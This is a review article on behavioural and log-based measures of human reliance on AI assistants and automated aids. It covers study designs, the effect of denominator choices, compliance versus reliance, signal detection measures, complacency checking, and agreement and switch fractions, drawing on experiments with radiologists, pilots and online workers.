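# Behavioral and log-based measures of reliance on AI assistants

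## What reliance is and what an interaction record shows

Reliance on an AI assistant means acting on its output, such as by copying an answer into a report, merging suggested code, sending a drafted email, or approving a payment. Researchers usually infer this behavior from an interaction trace, the time-stamped record of what a user and an assistant did (clicks, keystrokes, prompts, edits, approvals). Psychologists who study advice-taking have long counted how often people follow an advisor. Companies that sell AI products now count accepted suggestions and approved actions in a similar way.

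An employee asks an assistant which expense code applies to a hotel bill. The assistant proposes a code, the employee clicks "accept" four seconds later, and the log records the prompt, the answer and the acceptance. The employee may have checked the code against a list on the desk. They may have already had the same code in mind and wanted confirmation. They may not care, because the finance department corrects wrong codes anyway. Or they may have deferred to the assistant, either without a view of their own or despite having a different one. The log entry is the same in all four cases, whether the code was right or wrong. Longer records, such as chat transcripts, have the same limit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that transcripts show what users write next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

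### The basic terms

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behavior, what the person actually does with the system. A user can trust an assistant and never open it, or distrust it and still use it daily because a deadline is close.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also cites a stricter definition, under which people must be able to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every answer without judging it, from an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, overrelies five times and never underrelies. That is a good record by the first definition, but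 it doesn't meet the second.

All of these terms except trust and reliance depend on a ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score advice and decisions. Nobody disputes the answer to an arithmetic problem, but in other tasks a panel supplies it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool, and counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 earlier readers had marked it. Those readers agreed only weakly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance), partly because the researchers had favored difficult images. A radiologist scored as overrelying on the AI may therefore have agreed with a sizeable minority of the panel.

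### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behavior

Asking people how much they trust an assistant is not a substitute for examining logs, because trust guides the intention to rely, while the action also depends on other factors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do.

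*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between how students rated an AI advisor and how they responded to its advice. Students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could revise their answers. With one group of 37, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's own answer, and 61% of the group switched to the model's answer. Afterwards, the same group rated how likely they would be to follow this advisor in a real situation, giving an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

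The gap between ratings and behavior is somewhat smaller than it looks. The student had felt especially unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers calculated that guessing alone would have produced a switch about 40% of the time across the experiment. The three groups also ranked in the same order on both measures. Students whose assistant had always been right rated it 4.1 and followed it 95% of the time, while those whose assistant had been right half the time rated it 3.9 and followed it 80% of the time. But nobody could have guessed from the third group's score of 2.5 that most of its students had just done what the assistant argued for.

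In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers. The students still noticed, and reported in the survey, that the reliable assistant had made fewer errors than the others, but they now followed a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a consistently right one.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425) and accounts for about 18% of the differences between participants in how often they followed the advice. More trusting participants also used the underlying evidence less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), some students had little trust in the AI, complaining of hallucinations and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. Interviews can't show how common this is.

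How well reported trust predicts reliance also depends on the kind of trust question. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) says earlier studies found that a person's general propensity to trust does not predict reliance. It instead relates the trust a user reports at the end of one problem to what the user does on the next. A rating that close to the decision may well predict reliance better, but reliance itself still has to be measured.

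### Sequential and concurrent designs

To separate deference from prior agreement, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered without the AI. The sequential design therefore asks for an answer before and after showing the AI's advice, and records both answers along with the advice. Most versions descend from the judge-advisor system, which psychologists developed to study human advice and in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" comments on it. In one trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

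In a concurrent design, the participant sees the task and the advice together and answers once. This is closer to how many products work, but the record contains only the advice and one answer. If the two match, the participant may have deferred to the advice or may have reached the same answer independently.

When people agree with an AI, they would often have given the same answer without it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, participants answered before seeing any advice, and on trials where the AI was right, 89% of these first answers matched its prediction. A concurrent design, which shows the advice alongside the task, would have recorded those matches as agreement with the AI. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations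 reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, notes that agreement among participants in that experiment who saw the recommendation first cannot establish that they took the advice.

Comparing an advised group with a no-advice control group gives the average effect of the advice but does not identify which individual decisions it changed. Scores based on changes of mind, such as the switch fraction or relative AI reliance, therefore need an initial answer, given before the advice, for every decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure and four used a concurrent one (some used both).

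### Asking for a first answer changes what people do

In the sequential design, having to commit to an answer before seeing the advice can change how people treat that advice, so the design can affect the reliance it is meant to measure.

Fogliato and colleagues compared two groups of radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Eleven saw the AI's inferences together with the X-ray, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings where the panel's verdict was most dependable, the second group was more accurate than the first when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%), so its lower agreement did not come from better judgment of the AI. With so few participants, these differences are suggestive at best.

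Yan's larger experiment found an effect in the same direction for bad advice. It randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups. One worked without AI, and the other two judged classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them deliberately misleading. Under misleading advice, trainees who judged first had higher odds of a correct final answer than the other AI group (odds ratio 1.91) and lower odds of copying the recommendation completely (0.40). Under good advice they did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), a result compatible with either no effect or a real loss.

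However, people who answer first do not always use the AI less. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave participants two well-known brain teasers and three ready-made ChatGPT prompts, all of which led to accurate help. Participants who could try a puzzle alone first used 52 prompts in total, while a group of similar size that had help available from the start used 26. The first group also scored higher, at 67% against 49%. They may have learned from an early attempt that the puzzle was harder than it looked. Because the attempt was optional, the comparison tests the effect of offering a first try.

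The advice in the puzzle study was always good, while some of the advice given to the radiologists and trainee teachers was wrong, which may explain part of the difference. In any case, a reliance figure from a sequential experiment describes people who have already committed to an answer, so it may be too low or too high for someone who opens a chatbot because they don't have one yet.

### From trace to measure

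Turning a trace into a number takes four choices, and published figures differ on all of them.

The researcher first chooses which recorded event counts as an instance of reliance, such as a click on "accept", a final answer identical to the advice, or a prompt sent. Even then, it can be unclear whether the event happened. Hussein Keke and colleagues removed 17 of their 150 recruits for inconsistent responses, for example reporting that they had used ChatGPT when the record contained no prompt, or the reverse.

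Each event then needs a label. The trace alone is enough to label an event "matched the advice". Labeling it "overreliance" also requires knowing the correct answer, and labeling it "changed their mind" requires the answer the person gave before seeing the advice.

The choice of denominator can change a reliance rate more than any real difference between users. Suppose one person answers 100 questions and, after seeing the AI's answer to each, answers again. The AI is wrong on 10. The person's first answer matches the AI's on 70 questions, including four of the 10 the AI gets wrong, and the person keeps all 70 answers. On the other 30, the person switches to the AI's answer 12 times, and the AI's answer is wrong in three of those cases.

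| What the researcher counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI | all 100 decisions | 82% |
| Switches to the AI's answer | all 100 decisions | 12% |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 30 initial disagreements | 40% |
| Final answers that match a wrong AI answer | all 100 decisions | 7% |
| Final answers that match a wrong AI answer | 10 wrong AI answers | 70% |
| Switches to a wrong AI answer | 6 initial disagreements with a wrong AI answer | 50% |

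Every row is calculated correctly from the same behavior, so a company that wanted to report low overreliance could report 7%, while a critic could report 70%.

The same pattern appears in real data. The radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's inferences changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses afterward. That is 0.7% of all their diagnoses, but about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed, which were the only ones they had much reason to reconsider.

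In the face-matching experiment, the conclusion reverses depending on whether overreliance includes cases where participants reached the AI's wrong answer on their own. Kokje and colleagues report overreliance as 2.12% of all decisions when advice appeared alongside the faces, and 0.9% when participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. The AI was wrong on 7.5% of trials, so these figures are about 28% and 12% of its errors. The 0.9% excludes participants who reached the AI's wrong answer unaided and so never saw its prediction. Including them raises the figure to 2.82% of decisions, or about 38% of the AI's errors, which is worse than when advice appeared alongside the faces. The 2.12% already included such participants, because a single answer can't be used to identify who would have made the same mistake without advice. The lower answer-first figure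 is relevant to how people respond to advice that contradicts them, while the higher one is relevant to how many wrong identifications remain in the final decisions.

The remaining choice is how to aggregate over users. If one heavy user accepts 90 of 100 suggestions and nine occasional users accept two of 10 each, the pooled acceptance rate is 57%, while the average of the ten users' own rates is 27%. The pooled rate weights every suggestion equally, so the heavy user counts for more than in the average, which weights every user equally. Experiments usually give participants similar numbers of trials, which keeps the two rates close, but users in product logs seldom receive similar numbers of suggestions.

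### The kinds of study

Experiments with known answers, the source of most of the figures above, are the most developed approach. They can identify a mistake with certainty, but mostly on short tasks with fixed options. Formal analysis compares observed behavior with what a rational decision-maker would have done with the same advice. Process records cover what happens between advice and decision, such as whether a user opened a source or ran the code. Product logs cover very large numbers of real decisions, but usually don't include a known correct answer or the user's answer before seeing the advice.

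Open-ended tasks fit the scheme of event, label and denominator least well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a person working with a language model may keep one paragraph of an answer, reject its conclusion and adopt its framing several turns later, so there is no single moment of acceptance. Researchers can still measure how much of the text the person kept, for example with edit distance, but for a cover letter or career advice they often have no correct answer to compare it with.

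## Measures taken from research on alarms and automated aids

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, inferred reliance from behavior long before chatbots existed. They observed pilots, control-room operators and students at simulators using autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids, and counted how often these people responded to warnings, missed failures and looked at instruments. Studies of AI assistants took much of their vocabulary and some of their measures from this work.

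### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided how people interact with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means an operator voluntarily switches an automated function on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how the people running it will perform.

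The concepts of overreliance and underreliance derive from misuse and disuse. Abuse has no counterpart in an interaction trace because it happens before the user starts work, but Parasuraman and Riley point out that it can cause both misuse and disuse. If a manager gives a claims clerk 30 seconds per case, the log will show the clerk accepting nearly every recommendation, and an analyst could easily attribute this to excessive trust.

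Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Lee and See argue that such errors depend partly on how well people's trust matches what the automation can do, and they describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

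Suppose someone works with three tools that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. A person who expects 58%, 79% and 96% is well calibrated, while one who expects 78%, 80% and 82% has poor resolution, because large differences between the tools hardly change their trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone may trust an assistant's translations but not its arithmetic (functional specificity), or adjust their trust when its performance changes from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

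These are properties of an attitude, and in behavior, following a tool as often as it is right doesn't guarantee good decisions. If someone follows 80 of 100 answers from a tool that is right 80% of the time, but chooses which ones to follow at random, they will on average follow 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones.

### Compliance and reliance

"Reliance" has a narrower meaning in research on alarms than in research on AI assistants. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when the warning system indicates that all is well.

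Suppose an alarm sounds 40 times in a month and the operator responds 36 times, so compliance is 90%. At 160 other checkpoints the alarm is silent, and the operator leaves the process alone at 152 of them, so reliance in Meyer's sense is 95%. Overall, the operator did what the alarm indicated 188 times out of 200, or 94%.

A second operator responds to only 28 of the 40 alarms (70%) but never checks the process while the alarm is silent (100% reliance), and so would miss any problem the alarm failed to detect. The combined figure is also 188 out of 200 (94%), even though the first operator answers most alarms and keeps some independent watch.

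Distinguishing compliance from reliance is useful in practice because false alarms give people reason to doubt an alarm when it sounds, while missed events give them reason to doubt its silence. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey note in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that several studies had found that misses and false alarms affect compliance and reliance differently, although researchers still disagreed about whether compliance and reliance are independent.

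Low compliance can also be a sensible reaction to a badly set alarm. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers choose the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If one in every 1,000 readings is dangerous, an alarm that detects 99% of dangerous readings but also sounds on 1% of safe ones will sound 99 times for real dangers and 999 times for safe readings over 100,000 readings. An operator who has stopped rushing to respond has correctly learned that most of these alarms are false.

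AI studies usually use one word for both behaviors. For example, Raees and Papangelis say that reliance measurements show whether users accept or reject AI advice, which is closer to compliance in Meyer's terms. They use "complying" for people who go along with an accurate system without judging its advice. Fogliato and colleagues also reported compliance in Meyer's sense when they gave how often radiologists marked a finding that the AI had flagged.

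The broader usage causes few problems in an experiment where the AI gives an answer on every trial, but it causes more with tools that give alerts only sometimes. Suppose a lawyer uses an assistant that flags risky clauses in contracts, and the log records what the lawyer did with each flag. If the lawyer has also stopped reading the unflagged clauses, that is reliance in Meyer's sense and possibly the more dangerous habit, but a count of accepted and dismissed flags would not include it.

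### Omission and commission errors

Each of Meyer's two responses can lead to an error. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong directive from the aid, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

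The aid gave no directive for six of the 100 events in the session and a wrong directive for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events with no directive, or 41%. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Because both groups saw identical events, the difference estimates how many misses the aid caused. The scoring was lenient because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

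Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23.1% made all six. The group without the aid had no directives to follow, so it has no comparable figure.

The students with the aid estimated that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was too low, yet they followed most of its incorrect directives. The joystick task demanded nearly constant attention, so some students may have obeyed the aid to avoid having to check the gauges.

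The aid also improved performance overall. On the 88 events where it was right, students with the aid responded correctly 83.03 times, compared with 71.85 for those without it. Across all 100 events, the scores were 88.67 with the aid and 83.68 without it. Judging from the arithmetic, the score without the aid includes full marks for the six events with wrong directives, so the aid's overall advantage may be somewhat understated. Commission errors alone would be a poor measure of whether people were better off with the aid.

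AI researchers readily adopted commission errors as a measure, calling them overreliance, but mostly did not adopt omission errors. Experiments built on the judge-advisor system give advice on every trial, so participants cannot miss an event because the aid failed to flag it.

### Sensitivity and bias

A compliance rate mixes two things, how well a person can tell good alarms from bad ones and how ready they are to respond at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates them. It needs two proportions: H, the share of genuine alarms to which the operator responds, and F, the share of false alarms to which the operator responds. Sensitivity is then

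d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means that the operator responds to false alarms as readily as to genuine ones. A common measure of bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

which is negative for someone inclined to respond and positive for someone inclined to hold back. Both formulas assume that the operator's impression of how convincing an alarm is follows a normal curve, with the same spread for genuine and false alarms.

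Suppose that 30 of the 40 alarms in the earlier example were genuine and 10 were false. The table compares three operators.

| Operator | Responses to 30 genuine alarms | Responses to 10 false alarms | Compliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 7 | 90% | 1.31 | −1.18 |
| B | 27 | 9 | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| C | 21 | 2 | 58% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

A and B have the same compliance, but B cannot tell genuine alarms from false ones. C distinguishes them about as well as A does but needs stronger evidence before responding. Whether A or C behaves better depends on the consequences of missed alarms and unnecessary responses. C ignores nine genuine alarms and A ignores one, so A would be better in a chemical plant. If every response stops a production line and the genuine alarms concern minor defects, C's caution may be better.

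The same formulas apply to AI advice, with H as the share of right advice that people follow and F as the share of wrong advice they follow. However, d′ calculated from final answers alone reflects what people know about the subject as well as their ability to judge the AI. Suppose an expert answers two-option questions without seeing the AI's advice and gets 90% right whether the AI is right or wrong. The expert will agree with 90% of the AI's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56. Limiting d′ to cases where the person first disagreed with the advice helps, but that requires a sequential design.

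The formula can also fail when there are few wrong directives, because a person may follow all of them, which makes F 100% and z infinite. Nearly a quarter of Skitka's aided students followed every wrong directive. Researchers often correct for this by adding half a response to the count and one to the total, but with only six wrong directives per person, the correction itself strongly affects the result.

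People do not always fully adjust their responses to the quality of a warning. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students performed a visual detection task using a warning that was either on or off. They partly adapted to how informative the warning was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were integrated with the information the students were judging. AI suggestions that appear inside the document a person is editing may be similarly hard to ignore, although the experiment did not test that.

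### Complacency and the checks a task requires

In human factors research, complacency means monitoring or cross-checking a machine too little. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not show whether an operator was complacent unless there is a standard for how much checking the situation warranted. They were disputing the inference that an operator who missed a failure must not have been paying attention. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from a safety consultancy, quotes their objection that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

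An operator with more instruments than they can watch at once can follow a monitoring schedule perfectly and still miss most failures. Suppose the operator glances at one of ten gauges every three seconds and so returns to each gauge every 30 seconds. If a reading goes into the red zone for ten seconds and then recovers, the operator will miss it about two times in three. Conversely, an operator who watches a single gauge all day will catch everything it shows but may be neglecting the other nine.

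Questionnaires can fail to identify the people who are not monitoring automation. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

A better approach is to record which information people look at and compare it with what they needed. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, who supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the simulation logged every reading they consulted. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that two to four specific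 readings are enough to verify most diagnoses in a later version of the same simulation. The researchers could list the readings needed to verify a diagnosis and calculate the share that a participant had opened.

According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis, and these people had generally been accepting its diagnoses without checking them adequately. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more than those who had only been warned that the aid could fail.

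Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe the checking in more detail in a companion experiment. They trained 24 engineering students and analyzed data from 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For one group, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

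Over the first nine faults, participants opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% followed it. Those who rejected it had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The aid was right on all nine earlier faults, so this difference in checking had not visibly affected the outcome until then, and a log of accepted diagnoses would not have revealed it.

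The researchers had no such list for the periods when the aid was silent, so they counted how many readings people opened per minute. The average was 19.06 in the group that had experienced missed faults and 14.43 in the group that had not. The first group therefore checked more often, but we can't tell from these counts whether either group checked often enough. At the first missed fault, 80% of the group without that experience failed to notice it in time, compared with 18.2% of the group with it. Yet individuals who caught the fault did not differ significantly in their earlier checking from those who missed it. With 23 participants, the study could have failed to detect a real difference, but the result also fits Moray and Inagaki's warning about inferring complacency from a miss.

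People who had experienced missed faults did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. An earlier experiment by the same research group found the reverse pattern, in which people who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more but did not monitor more while the aid was silent. People seem to have judged the aid's two functions separately, consistent with Lee and See's concept of functional specificity. A single complacency score for a whole system can therefore be misleading.

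People can also open a reading without taking it in. In the companion experiment, 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how this happens in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the person had looked at and what the readings showed. Of 88 engineering students, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, and would have received a perfect checking score based on their clicks, but four of them seemed to have looked with little or no awareness of what the readings meant. The fifth apparently saw the contradiction and accepted the aid's diagnosis anyway.

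The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues also shows why it is risky to attribute fewer errors entirely to more checking. Of the students who had seen the aid fail early in the session, 4.5% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. But the researchers compared checking only in the two groups that worked with the aid for longest. In those groups, students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings and two accepted the wrong diagnosis, while the others checked 92.0% and three accepted it. Most of the difference in errors came from the groups with shorter sessions, where no one who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with six who had not. Decision time did not differ significantly between the two long-session groups, so measuring time alone would have missed the difference in checking.

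The checking score addresses only part of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it sets a standard for how to verify a diagnosis once someone has decided to verify it. Whether an operator should verify every diagnosis from an aid that is nearly always right depends on how much effort checking takes and how serious a mistake would be. Settling that requires a model of how an ideal decision-maker would use the advice.

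### What does not carry over to chatbots

An alarm is either on or off, and engineers can often estimate how frequently each state is wrong. In the experiments above, the researchers controlled the failures. A chatbot, by contrast, gives a long answer that differs each time someone asks. One answer may mix sound claims with false ones, and users may accept only parts of it, as Ibrahim and colleagues noted. H and F therefore have no obvious unit to count. Lee and See had already warned that reliance is often a matter of degree, although they treated it as switching automation on or off to keep their discussion manageable.

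Meyer's narrower kind of reliance is especially hard to transfer to chatbots. An alarm monitors a process continuously, so its silence implies that all is well. A chatbot's silence before anyone consults it carries no such information, so a user who does nothing in the meantime is not relying on it. The nearest equivalent is an omission from an answer, as when someone asks an assistant to list the problems in a contract, the list leaves one out, and the person looks no further. To find such cases in a log, a researcher has to know what the answer should have contained.

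Failure rates are also less stable, because chatbot users choose which questions to ask. Someone who asks only when stuck will get wrong answers more often than someone who also asks questions they could have answered alone. Two users can therefore have the same compliance with the same product while facing quite different error rates.

Advice with more content may also affect people differently from a bare warning. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. Both helped when they were accurate and did harm when they were not, and this difference was larger with the aid that made recommendations. Bahner and colleagues thought it unclear in 2008 whether findings from on-or-off warnings held for the diagnostic aid in their own simulation, and a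 chatbot that explains its recommendation in several paragraphs differs even more from such warnings.

When these measures are applied to AI assistants, the greatest loss is perhaps the standard for how much checking a task requires. In the spacecraft simulation, a few known readings are enough to settle most diagnoses, and the log records a click for each reading a participant opens. Nobody can list the checks needed for a summary of a legal dispute, and a reader who knows the case may not need to open any sources. Researchers who study chatbots and coding assistants can count the sources people open and the tests they run, but they seldom know how many of those checks the answer required.

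## Agreement, switching and weight of advice

In most laboratory studies of AI advice, participants choose from fixed options or estimate a number, and the AI gives an answer every time. Researchers therefore don't have to decide which parts of a long chatbot answer a person followed. They can measure how often participants end up with the AI's answer, how often they change their own answer to match it, or how far they move an estimate toward it.

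### Agreement and switch fractions

The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the same share, calculated only over decisions in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's.

Suppose a group of users makes 100 decisions between two options, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer. At first, the user and the AI are both right in 50 decisions, only the user is right in 10, only the AI is right in 30, and neither is right in 10. Because there are only two options, the user and the AI also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 60 decisions and disagree in 40. The users then switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the disagreements and keep all their other answers. Their switch fraction is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and their agreement fraction is (60 + 24) out of 100, or 84%.

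As long as nobody abandons an answer that already matched the AI's, the two fractions are related by

agreement fraction = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

where *a* is the share of first answers that match the AI's and *s* is the switch fraction. Here that is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84. If these users had ignored the AI completely, their agreement fraction would still have been 60%. If they had switched in 70% of disagreements instead of 60%, it would have risen by only four points. On an easier task where 90% of first answers match, the same switch fraction of 60% gives an agreement fraction of 96%.

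The two fractions can rank groups in opposite orders. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants in the "overtrust" condition had a higher agreement fraction than those in the "undertrust" condition, but a lower switch fraction. This can happen when one group initially agrees more often. A group that starts with 80 matches in 100 decisions and switches in five of the other 20 has an agreement fraction of 85% and a switch fraction of 25%. A group that starts with 50 matches and switches in 25 of the other 50 has an agreement fraction of 75% and a switch fraction of 50%.

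### The experiments that made them standard

Later studies usually take their definitions of agreement and switching from Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. The researchers tested whether people follow a model more when told it is more accurate. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 online workers predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. For each date, they read about the two people and how one had rated the other, predicted whether the rater would want to meet again, saw the model's prediction, and could then revise their own.

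Some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy. The others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, so the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the stated accuracy. Halfway through, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

In the first half, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or not given. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation between participants in the agreement fraction and 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction. After the feedback, these figures fell to 0.7% and 1.4%. Yin and colleagues also compared their ten groups (five levels of stated accuracy, with and without a bonus for correct answers) in pairs. In the second half, no pair differed significantly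 in agreement, but five pairs differed in switching.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Among participants who had learned that it was right only 55% of the time, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% no longer had a detectable effect on either fraction. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy in the first half and gave everyone the same predictions in the second. People agreed with the model and switched to its predictions more often if it had done well in the first half, but the evidence was far stronger for switching. Among people told that the model was 50% accurate, the p-value was 0.032 for agreement and about three in a billion for switching. This is probably because agreement also counts first answers that already matched the AI's, which dilute any change in how people respond to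 it (see the formula above).

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, considered the switch fraction a stricter measure than agreement. They asked 72 online workers to each make 40 predictions from census data about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After giving their own answer, participants chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. If both answers were visible and matched, the computer recorded the shared answer automatically. Unlike a switch, agreement could therefore occur without a decision to follow the AI.

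Participants who also saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often overall than those who didn't, mainly when the AI was more than 80% confident, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and both tended to struggle with the same cases. When the AI was confident, there were few disagreements, and when it was unsure, the participants' own answers were no better than the AI's.

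In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues showed nine more people an explanation of each prediction instead of a confidence score. They compared this group with nine people who had seen confidence scores and nine who had seen neither. The three groups differed significantly in switching (p = 0.028) but not in agreement (p = 0.537). Groups this small provide only weak evidence that agreement was unaffected, but a researcher who had recorded only agreement would have missed the difference in switching.

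In the main experiment, half of the participants had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it. They could not know when they disagreed with it, so the researchers divided their "switches" by all trials instead of by disagreements. The switch rates of the two halves did not differ significantly, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the percentages measure different things. Someone who uses the AI's unseen answer in 60% of all trials, including many where it matched their own, gets the same score as someone who switches to the AI's answer in 60% of known disagreements.

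### Equal scores, unequal results

Yin et al. and Zhang et al. both called these fractions measures of trust, although they measure reliance. Neither fraction depends on whether the AI was right. For example, two groups could switch equally often across the 100 decisions described earlier, but on different decisions.

| First answers | Decisions | Switches in group A | Switches in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
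| Both right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 24 |

Both groups have an agreement fraction of 84% and a switch fraction of 60%. Group A ends with 72 correct answers (50 + 4 + 18), and group B with 84 (50 + 10 + 24). Group A switches 60% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so its members show no ability to tell good advice from bad. Group B takes most of the good advice and none of the bad. Relative AI reliance is 60% in A and 80% in B, and relative self-reliance is 40% in A and 100% in B, so these scores do distinguish the groups.

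Other groups with the same two fractions could be even less accurate than A. If the users' 10 correct answers in disagreements were all among the 24 they abandoned, only 64 final answers would be right. Accuracy on these decisions could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 84% with an agreement fraction of 84% and a switch fraction of 60%, depending on which answers people changed.

The assistant's designer would also need to treat the two groups differently. The AI alone is right in 80 of the 100 decisions, so group A would gain eight correct answers by always following it, while group B would lose four. A designer who saw only the two fractions could not know whether to encourage more or less switching.

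Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Lai and Tan in which more agreement with an AI improved people's decisions without improving their judgment of when to trust it. Participants tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right 51% of the time. Showing participants explanations or accuracy figures made them accept more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Their decisions still improved because the AI was much more accurate than people alone. With a weaker AI, the same extra acceptance could have made their decisions worse.

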